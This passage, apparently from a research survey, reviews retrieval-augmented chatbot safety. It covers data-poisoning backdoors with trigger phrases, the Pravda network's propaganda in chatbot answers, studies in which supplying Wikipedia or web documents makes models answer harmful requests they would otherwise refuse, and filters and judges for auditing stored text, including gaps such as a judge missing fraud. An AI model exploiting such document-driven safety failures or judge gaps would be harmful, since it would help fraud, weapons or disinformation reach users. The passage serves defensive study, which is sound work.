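| Amount that worked | Five texts per question, later one | 250 documents per model |
| Effect | A chosen false answer to a chosen question | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |
| Starts | As soon as the search can find the text | When developers release a model trained on it |
| Ends | When the search no longer returns the text | Slowly with further clean training, or when developers replace the model |

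Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents can teach a large model a false fact, and their largest model was small by the standards of leading assistants. A trigger phrase hardly occurs outside the planted documents, so nothing in the training data contradicts them, whereas a false claim about a famous person would have to compete with thousands of true ones.

The damage is also not necessarily permanent. In the experiments, another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually weakened during further training on clean text. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the data, but the researchers found no simple rule. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by DFRLab, a research lab of the Atlantic Council, maintains instead that the only remedy for poisoned training data is a complete and very expensive retraining. With a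 store, an operator can still act much faster by excluding the website from the search.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year but has few human readers, which is why many observers think the articles are meant for search engines and language models. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

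In a March 2025 report for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). According to The Decoder, Sadeghi and Blachez asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022.

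An academic test about seven weeks later found that chatbots supported false claims much less often. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned very specific details from Pravda articles. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 replies. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

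Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up replies that repeated a claim with replies that flagged it as disinformation. They argued that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite the Pravda network on all kinds of questions, but all 34 citations came in reply to NewsGuard's questions and the five about specific details. They concluded that the chatbots had instead run into data voids and used its sites because they found nothing better.

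This argument is stronger for training data than for retrieval. Training on millions of propaganda articles might well slant a model's answers to many questions. But a poisoned store would produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found, since a planted page affects only the questions it matches. Manipulators can also create data voids themselves. No reputable newspaper reports on an event that never happened, so anyone who invents an event creates a void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit voids in this way, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it mostly copies and translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

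Some data voids arise because many good newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China and elsewhere are free, as FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out. A chatbot may therefore find little about a subject that newspapers have covered well.

Three larger or more targeted tests followed in 2026. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 replies from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). About one in six replies supported the claims, and 52% refuted them outright. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) instead used 6,000 questions generated automatically from both propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

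| Test | What the questions were about | Replies | Repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Not in their summary | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, some of them obscure | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims in data voids | 256 | About 70% |
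| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10%, even on propaganda themes |

The results range from 5% to 70% mainly because the researchers asked different questions and counted differently. GDI counted a claim as repeated even when the model named its source and added a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated claims in 70% of its replies, but presented them as true in only 28% of those, or about 20% of all replies. Mistral Large presented them as true in about 34% of all its replies.

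One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI states that it had not, and that only Russian state-aligned sites claimed otherwise. Claude repeated the claim but explained that every report it had found went back to the Russian Defence Ministry. Over eight attempts, Mistral sometimes found no evidence for the claim, sometimes reported it with or without a warning, and sometimes simply answered that Russia had taken the village.

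Together, the tests indicate that chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin claims when asked ordinary questions about the war, but often do when nobody else has written about the subject. Greene and Shapiro's sample is by far the largest, so it is the best guide to ordinary questions. None of the tests shows how often real users ask about subjects that nobody else has covered. They may do so more often than the word "obscure" suggests, since people are most likely to ask a chatbot about a strange story just after seeing it on social media.

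Excluding known propaganda sites does not necessarily solve the problem. When GDI removed 191 of them from Claude's search, they almost disappeared from the results, but the number of replies that agreed with a claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample was too small to show whether the exclusion made a difference.

It is harder to establish whether models have also learned the network's claims in training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny share of its billions of pages, but they could affect what models learn about subjects that few other sites cover.

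Text in the archive does not always reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open base model from Meta, the openings of known propaganda articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. It reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the archive had stored at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or each may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it. The model's training data end in 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover the Pravda network.

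A model can also pick up the slant of its training text without memorising any article. CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models* reports that an open model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions after extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state. General state media text had a smaller effect, and other Chinese text had the smallest. The extra training used concentrated propaganda, whereas normal training mixes propaganda with other text from the web. Developers can also remove known propaganda sources before training, as the makers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, did with the Pravda network's websites.

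## Why adding documents can make a model answer harmful requests

Accurate documents can still cause harm by leading a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a well-trained model refuses to write a phishing email that looks as if it came from a bank. But if a RAG system first searches Wikipedia and gives the model an article on how to recognise phishing, the model may write the email, even though the article contains no phishing email and is meant to protect people.

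Adding documents can make a model answer harmful requests, even when the documents contain no harmful text. Many developers expected replies based on such documents to be at least as safe as replies from the model alone.

### Eleven models and Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from nine existing collections and covered 16 kinds of risk, including malware, fraud and misinformation. The researchers assumed that no model should answer any of them, with or without documents.

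Each model received each question under three sets of instructions. The first provided no documents and told the model to use only its own knowledge. The second provided the top five results from a BM25 search of English Wikipedia, split into 20.5 million passages, and told the model to use only those. The third allowed it to use both the documents and its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a model made to judge safety, was the only judge of whether the replies were safe.

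The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge labelled unsafe. Of the two versions with documents, it includes only the stricter one, because their results were nearly identical. The last column combines the two columns before it.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents | All replies with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
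| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
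| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Llama-3-8B went from unsafe replies in seven of the 16 risk categories to unsafe replies in all of them. The other three models hardly changed, for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost everything with or without documents. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without safety training, was already very unsafe without them. Gemma-7B was poor at using documents.

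To find out whether the documents were to blame, An and colleagues had two models check each set of five for harmful answers to the question. They counted a document as harmful only if both models did, and then went through the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, mostly because articles on famous malware partly answered questions about writing it. The other 94.7% were safe. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe replies is therefore

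0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Unsafe replies were four times as likely after harmful documents as after safe ones, but there were so few harmful documents that they contributed little to the total. Of roughly 511 unsafe replies, about 418 (82%) followed safe documents and 93 followed harmful ones. Without any documents, the model gave only about 17 unsafe replies. Removing every harmful document would have lowered the rate of unsafe replies only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then turned out like the rest.

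An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, when asked for a speech to mislead the public about climate change, it wrote one using a passage on why people deny climate change and how to counter that denial. In other cases, the model added harmful material from its own parameters, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

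The exact percentages may be too high. Llama Guard 2 often flagged harmless documents, so An and colleagues added a second judge for the documents. Llama Guard 2 may also have flagged some harmless replies, since a reply that summarises an encyclopedia article looks much like a document. This would inflate the figures with documents more than those without, but it is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold increase, and the replies printed in the paper are plainly unsafe.

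### Supplying the answer or only the topic

An and colleagues used whatever the search returned, so they could not control how closely the documents matched the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles on dangerous subjects and write questions that the articles would help to answer. They then put 346 of these questions to five small open models under four conditions:

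- No documents.
- One document containing the answer, at least in part.
- Usually three documents on the same topic, none of which contained any of the answer.
- Usually three random documents on harmless subjects such as birds or trees.

Another model rated the answer document as fully covering the question in 58% of cases and partly covering it in 42%. In every condition with documents, the model being tested was instructed to use only those documents.

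The researchers measured accuracy, meaning whether the reply contained the specific information the question asked for, and harmfulness, as labelled by safety judges. The table shows only accuracy, and a high figure is bad because it means the model often gave the information that a harmful request asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
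| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models became far more likely to answer a harmful question correctly when a document contained the answer. The documents were ordinary, unaltered Wikipedia articles, so an operator could have the same problem even if nobody has poisoned its document store.

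The models that were best at answering harmless questions from documents tended to be less accurate on the harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers had predicted the reverse. Better models may also have better safety training, but with only five models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

The judges' harmfulness scores were lower than the accuracy scores. Some correct replies described historical events or nonviolent crimes in ways that the judges accepted but probably should not have. Others gave the requested information with a note that it was for educational purposes only. Every model's harmfulness score was highest when the documents included the answer and lowest when the documents were random.

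Documents that were on topic but lacked the answer had mixed effects. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, harmfulness stayed about the same as without documents or fell. For Phi, it rose slightly but remained very low. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 15.9% to 17.3%, so the extra harmful replies mostly did not contain the specific answer the researchers had in mind. One of Qwen's replies began with a statement that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful advice that did not come from them.

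### When the judges disagree

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three safety judges (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and counted a reply as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. They measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most replies are safe, so two judges that each flagged a random 17% of replies would still agree on 72% of them. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, which is fairly good, but ShieldGemma had only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

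ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of the replies about chemical weapons, more than Llama Guard (15.8%) or WildGuard (19.0%). But it flagged only 0.2% of the replies about fraud and scams, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but do not explicitly include fraud. Anyone who tested a banking chatbot with ShieldGemma alone would conclude that the chatbot hardly ever helped fraudsters.

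An and colleagues used a single judge, which agreed with another judge on 85% of replies. If each judge had flagged about 17% of those replies, that agreement would mean a kappa of only about 0.47. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages, because the three judges in the later study mostly showed the same pattern across models and conditions.

### Two kinds of refusal

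A model can decline a harmful request because the request is harmful or because the documents do not contain the answer. Both replies leave the user without the information and may begin with "I'm sorry", so a simple test counts both as safe. Only a refusal based on harm shows that the safety training worked.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had another model sort the refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when documents on the right topic were added, and more common still with random documents. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a request about a violent text on the ground that the subject was harmful, and suggested where to turn for help. With random documents, it replied only that the documents were about gardening and plant management and did not mention the text.

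A model that refuses a harmful question only because it lacks the information can answer once someone adds the right document. Under the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 0.3% of the harmful questions when given random documents and 41.3% when given the right document. An operator who tested the system with a poor search or an incomplete document collection could therefore mistake refusals caused by missing information for the result of good safety training, and the system would become more dangerous as the search improved.

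Gemma-7B likewise appeared safe in An and colleagues' test partly because it was bad at answering questions from documents. When the researchers gave each model 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Gemma refused 22.2%, usually because it wrongly concluded that the answer was missing, and got only 42.5% right. The other ten models refused fewer than 5% and got at least 63.6% right.

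Sorting refusals by reason is not always easy. Two people checked 100 of the model's labels in the later study and agreed with about 85% of them. Most of their disagreements were over replies that were not really refusals, since they apologized for missing information and then gave it anyway.

### Systems that decide when to search

In these experiments, the model received the documents along with the question. A search agent instead decides whether to search and what to search for, which gives it more chances to refuse.

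Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five models on their own with agents that used the same models to search Wikipedia or the web. Qwen-2.5-3B refused 96% of 200 unsafe prompts on its own, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia. Web search did not significantly change the safety score of the one model tested on 250 harmless prompts.

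For comparison, Yu and colleagues included "uncensored" versions of the open models, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. Some search agents refused even less often than these, mostly on questions about social bias, where a refusal is not always the best reply. For example, one question was whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, which has a factual answer. On plainly harmful requests, the uncensored models were generally still the worst.

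*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested simple RAG alongside search agents. The RAG system always searched Wikipedia with the user's own words, while the agents could search it up to three times or not at all. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 313 harmful instructions.

| Model | Alone | Simple RAG | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
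| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

For all three Qwen models, the agent was much safer than simple RAG, presumably because it could refuse without searching. With the largest model, the agent was no less safe than the model alone. But when Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B agent to answer ordinary questions better, its rate of unsafe replies rose from 27.3% to 36.3%. The training rewarded only correct answers and made the agent search more often, including with unsafe queries.

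Agents that made an unsafe query also gave unsafe replies more often. This does not prove that the query caused the reply, because a model that has already begun to go along with a harmful request is likely to write both.

### What the documents do to the model

The studies suggest four explanations: that the documents are harmful, that their length weakens the effect of safety training, that their topic draws out harmful knowledge already in the model, or that the instruction to answer from them leads the model to treat a dangerous request as an ordinary summarising task.

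Harmful documents clearly add to the problem. All five of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's models were most harmful when their input contained the answer. In An and colleagues' test, every model's rate of unsafe replies was higher with harmful documents, though part of the difference may come from the questions, since those that led to harmful documents were mostly about malware. But harmful documents cannot explain the 418 unsafe replies that Llama-3-8B gave with safe documents. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the results of their trained 7B agent, the rate fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

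Adding long text is not enough by itself to make a model less safe, although length is a plausible cause because much safety training uses short conversations. Adding articles about birds made models safer. The added text doesn't need to be long, either. An and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, each found that a single document could noticeably change a model's behaviour. An and colleagues did get more unsafe replies with more documents, but those documents were also on the topic of the question, so length may not explain the increase.

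In the best test of the topic itself, *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests. They sorted the pages into five levels, from those that warned against the act to those that helped with it. Eight open models then had to fetch a page and carry out the request based on its content. A judge scored each reply from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance.

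The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the topic and 1.72 with a page on something else. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. In the phishing example, an article warning about phishing would make the model more likely to write the email.

To see what in the warning pages had this effect, Nawal and colleagues took 50 cases in which a page had made Qwen-2.5-7B more harmful, and estimated the probability that its reply would open like a refusal. Without a page, this was 83%. With the warning page it was 18%. When they replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept the warning tone, the probability recovered to 65%, and with an unrelated page it was 77%. The subject matter therefore did most of the work. (They chose cases where the effect had already occurred, so the typical drop would be smaller.)

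The harmful details mostly came from the model. When warning pages made two Qwen models more harmful, about 90% of the three-word sequences in their replies did not appear on the page. The replies were usually closer to what the same model wrote with no page and its tendency to refuse switched off than to the page. This fits An and colleagues' impression that models add material from their own parameters.

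The effect of the instruction to summarise is harder to test separately. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse direct requests but not to refuse when their task is to combine information from sources. But the instruction cannot be enough by itself, because the random documents came with the same instruction. An and colleagues also tried letting the models use their own knowledge, which made almost no difference to the results, but they still asked the models to answer from the documents.

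Changing the instructions or the order of events has some effect. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards. This raised refusals by LLaMA-3.2-3B with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, close to its 98% alone, but with GPT-4o-mini, refusals fell from 85% to 76%. Nawal and colleagues had models fetch the page in one turn and revealed the harmful request only in the next. The average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44, perhaps because models are less likely to refuse a harmful request once they have fetched a page for it. Swapping the page for one on another subject lowered the score about four times as much.

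The results suggest that some models treat a harmful question as an ordinary one when they are given a document on the topic and asked to answer from it. They then draw on whatever they have already learned to answer the question. A document that contains the answer makes the problem worse and affects more models.

### Why the two Wikipedia studies disagree

An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser, agree that a model's safety without documents poorly predicts its safety with them. They also agree that the models that are safest on their own tend to stay among the safest when given documents, with exceptions such as Qwen. But safe documents made most of the models An and colleagues tested less safe, whereas in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's later study, documents on the right topic clearly made only one model less safe.

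The judges flagged only one of Llama-3.1-8B's 346 replies, and the smaller number of questions does not explain this. If its rate of unsafe replies had risen from 0.3% to 7.9%, as Llama-3-8B's did, the judges would have flagged about 27.

The choice of models probably matters a great deal, since the two studies have no models in common. Nawal and colleagues tested three of the later study's models with pages that warned against the harmful act, and their results match that study's. The average score of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma-3-12B from 2.02 to 1.97, changes small enough to be chance. By contrast, three of An and colleagues' models were versions of Mistral-7B or built on it, and all three were fairly unsafe to begin with.

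The questions differed too. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which a model can write without any particular fact. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests, as well as legal and medical advice, and asked for specific information from one Wikipedia article. A model that has to use only the documents has reason to refuse when it cannot find that information in them. This would produce refusals where An and colleagues got harmful text.

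The later study also defined "safe" more strictly, rejecting any document on the topic that answered even part of the question. An and colleagues counted a set as safe unless both checking models found a harmful answer in it, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful fragments. BM25 also selected those passages by the words they shared with the question, so the passages may have been more closely related to the question than articles chosen for their general subject.

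Running both sets of questions on the same models with the same judges would show how much each of these differences matters, but nobody has done this yet.

### Newer and commercial models

Most of this evidence concerns small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the companies' terms of service and could have led to a ban.

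The effect is smaller in larger models but does not disappear. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Google's open Gemma 3 model on the 200 unsafe prompts. Without search, each version refused at least 99%. With Wikipedia search, the smallest, with one billion parameters, refused 68%, and the largest, with 27 billion, refused 94%. On a harder set of 250 harmful tasks, even the largest model's refusal rate fell from 91% to 70%.

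Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of warning pages on six commercial or very large models, leaving copyright requests out of the average. The pages made all six models' replies slightly more harmful. Average scores on the five-point scale rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An and colleagues also found that Claude barely changed.

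All of these models are now old. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026) tested a more recent one, GPT-5.2, among others, by asking for harmless tasks, such as translation, on harmful text supplied by the user. It found that GPT-5.2 was still highly vulnerable, and that models in general gave fewer harmful replies when they relied more on their own knowledge. This supports the idea that safety training can fail when the task is to process a given text. It does not show how often GPT-5.2 would answer a harmful question because of a document it had found, and none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

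Developers of newer models may have reduced the problem by including searches in safety training. Zhan and colleagues showed that this can work by training agents on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests. They rewarded correct answers to the ordinary questions. For harmful requests, they penalized unsafe replies and rewarded safe ones, with larger rewards for more helpful replies. They also gave each search query a small bonus or penalty depending on whether it was safe.

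After this training, the 7B agent gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of the 313 harmful instructions, compared with 36.3% for the agent trained only to answer well. It answered ordinary questions just as accurately. On prompts that disguised the harmful request, for instance as role-play, the rate fell from 87.3% to 1.9%. The agent improved partly because it searched less often, for 4.9% of the harmful instructions instead of 68.6%. The smaller 3B agent improved less and still gave unsafe replies to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

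## Checking stored text before it is used

An operator can examine a RAG system's documents before the chatbot uses them, although safe documents do not guarantee a safe reply. If the chatbot instead selects from a store of ready-made replies, the store is finite, so the operator can in principle examine everything the chatbot could say. This is usually why people consider retrieval easier to audit than generation. In practice, the store may be far too large to read, and a reply that looks harmless on its own may do harm in the wrong conversation.

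### Reading, sampling and searching

The team behind CASPR, a socialbot from the University of Texas at Dallas, picked 272 clean children's jokes by hand for one of its stores (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *CASPR*). A reviewer spending five seconds on each joke could read them all in about 23 minutes. At the same speed, reading the 100 million sentences in Iruda's reply store would take about 139,000 hours.

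An auditor can read a random sample instead. If a share p of the store is harmful, the chance that n random lines include no harmful one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the stored lines are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of containing no harmful lines. An auditor who spends four hours reading such a sample and finds nothing harmful can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the store is harmful. In a store of 100 million lines, that could still be 100,000 harmful lines. To lower that limit to 1,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 lines without finding a harmful one, which takes more than 400 hours.

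Sampling is better at measuring a common problem than at finding rare text. If 30 of the 3,000 lines are harmful, the true share is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, so the store needs cleaning. But a sample can easily miss rare text, including text that somebody has planted. Zou and colleagues needed only five planted texts to make a RAG system give a false answer to a question. A random sample of 3,000 texts from their store of 2.7 million would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the five.

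A random sample of stored lines gives every line the same weight, although the ranker may pick one line thousands of times and another never. Testers can find out what users would see by sending the system a few thousand typical messages and reading its replies. This lets them judge each returned line in context, but they learn little about lines that only an unusual message would bring up.

A program can search the whole store, for example by checking all 100 million sentences for anything shaped like a phone number. Searching for text that resembles known harmful text also helps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged posts from the social network Bluesky by hand under its rules. Of 1,000 random posts, 2.7% were unsafe. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that were closest in meaning to posts it had labelled, 34.6% were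 unsafe. An auditor who starts from known bad examples might therefore find harm about 13 times as often as one who reads at random. However, this method tends to find the kinds of harm the auditor already knows about.

### A word list and a classifier from 2018

Most operators leave the bulk of the checking to software. In the Alexa Prize, many teams took text from Reddit and Twitter, which contain plenty of abuse, so Amazon built a classifier for them. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, explain how they trained it without having people label millions of comments:

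1. They counted how often words from a list of about 800 offensive terms occurred in each of more than 5,000 Reddit forums, and ranked the forums accordingly.
2. They trained a first classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had already labelled.
3. From the worst forums they took 10 million comments that contained a listed word or that the first classifier rated as very likely to be toxic. From the cleanest forums they took 10 million that passed both checks.
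4. They trained the final classifier to tell the two sets apart.

The test set contained 5,929 things that users had said to socialbots, of which 1,517 were "sensitive", a category that included insults, sexual remarks, racism and threats. Of the utterances that the word list alone flagged, 99.4% were sensitive, but it caught only 24.6% of all the sensitive utterances. The final classifier caught 92.0% and correctly passed 97.0% of the harmless ones.

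These rates have different consequences in a store, where harmful lines are usually much rarer than in the test. Suppose 1% of a store's million lines are harmful, and each filter works exactly as well as it did in the test.

| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful lines removed | 2,460 | 9,200 |
| Harmful lines missed | 7,540 | 800 |
| Harmless lines removed | 990 | 29,700 |
| Share of removed lines that were harmful | 71% | 24% |

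(Only a few harmless utterances in the test set off the word list, so the figure of 990 is very rough.)

About 90% of what the classifier flagged in Amazon's test was sensitive. In the hypothetical store, though, three quarters of what it removes is harmless, because there are 99 harmless lines for every harmful one and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the harmless lines.

Removing harmless lines by mistake does fairly little damage to a store, because the chatbot still has 961,100 lines to choose from and a person could recheck the 38,900 removed ones in about 54 hours. The damage is greater if the lost lines are concentrated on a few subjects, such as religion or illness, because the chatbot can then hardly discuss them. The 800 harmful lines that were missed are harder to deal with, since they make up only about one in 1,200 of the remaining lines. A further sample of 3,000 would probably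 include two or three of them.

The figures for stored replies could be quite different, because the test used what users said. Half of the utterances had four words or fewer, and the examples include "you're stupid" and "tell me something dirty". Old forum messages are longer and often insult people less directly. No filter in the study caught the sarcastic sentence "You've done so well for someone with your education level."

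Khatri and colleagues also point out that recent events can make harmless text sensitive. For example, a reviewer might approve a joke about an airline that would seem cruel the day after a crash. An audit can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the stored text.

### Newer moderation models

Current moderation models are language models trained or instructed to recognise many kinds of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest, a model from the company Reflection that scores a reply from 0 to 1 in each of 14 categories, from fraud to biological weapons. The operator chooses the threshold above which the system flags a reply. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms.

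Reflection tested models on 4,338 replies, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe ones. Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of the harmful replies, while none of the seven other open models caught more than about 66%. Some general-purpose models did much worse because nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the 5% limit discarded many correct detections along with the false alarms.

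The two tests aren't comparable, even though the result looks no better than the 92.0% of 2018. Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included replies to borderline requests, whereas many of Amazon's examples were crude. In the invented store, a 5% limit would still allow up to 49,500 false alarms. The new model also assesses each reply together with the request that prompted it, but a stored line has no request until a user writes one.

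The posts in the Bluesky study are more like a store of human messages, though many also had images. On the random posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the unsafe posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms but caught only 12%, much like Amazon's old word list. These percentages are rough because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe.

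The results depended on the instructions as well as the model. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to the short category definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and their decisions came closer to those of the human reviewers. A version of Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was based on, even when given Bluesky's full policy. That result is another reason not to rely on one safety judge, as is the disagreement between judges about the same replies.

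Stored text on specialist subjects needs checks designed for those subjects. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender or regulator assigns to an asset. A text about hiding large haircuts could help someone mislead investors, but a general moderation model may not flag it. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on financial, medical and legal examples. On a test labelled by experts in these fields, it beat WildGuard, a general moderation model, by up to 15.3% at classifying replies. A bank that checked its documents with only a general model could miss the harm most relevant to its customers.

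### Harm that depends on the conversation

Even a perfect check of single lines would miss replies that are harmful only in answer to certain messages. "Just add two more, you can't really overdo it" is acceptable advice about plant food, but a chatbot might say it to someone with sleeping pills. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiaSafety, a collection of such cases made up of messages and replies, mostly from Reddit, with some replies by chatbots. People first checked that each reply was acceptable by itself, then the researchers labelled it as safe or unsafe in answer to the message. The reply "Aren't you?" is an ordinary question, but it is an insult when the user has just called the chatbot a troll.

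DiaSafety has 5,181 unsafe pairs and 6,311 safe ones. The researchers tested two widely used toxicity detectors, Perspective and Detoxify, on a tenth of the pairs. When given only the reply, the detectors caught 6.3% and 5.3% of the unsafe cases. Such low rates were almost inevitable because the researchers had already removed any reply that Detoxify rated above 0.3 for toxicity. The figures therefore show that a line-by-line check with such tools will miss nearly all harm of this kind, but not how common that harm is.

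When given the user's message as well, the detectors caught about 60% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 40% to 45% of the safe ones, probably because nasty words in the message triggered them. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on pairs of messages and replies caught 85.8% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged about 14% of the safe ones.

Some of this harm can be detected from the wording of the reply alone. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise particular kinds of unsafe reply, both with and without the user's message. From the reply alone, the classifiers caught 91.4% of cases in which a chatbot gave medical advice it was not qualified to give, almost as many as with the message (92.5%). The message helped much more with biased opinions about a social group, raising the share caught from 42.9% to 71.4%.

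An operator could therefore remove nearly everything that sounds like medical advice from a general chatbot's stored replies. But the line about plant food would remain, because it doesn't sound medical. To catch it, the operator would have to check replies during the conversation, or a tester would have to think beforehand of a message that makes the line harmful.

### James Bond and the word "bond"

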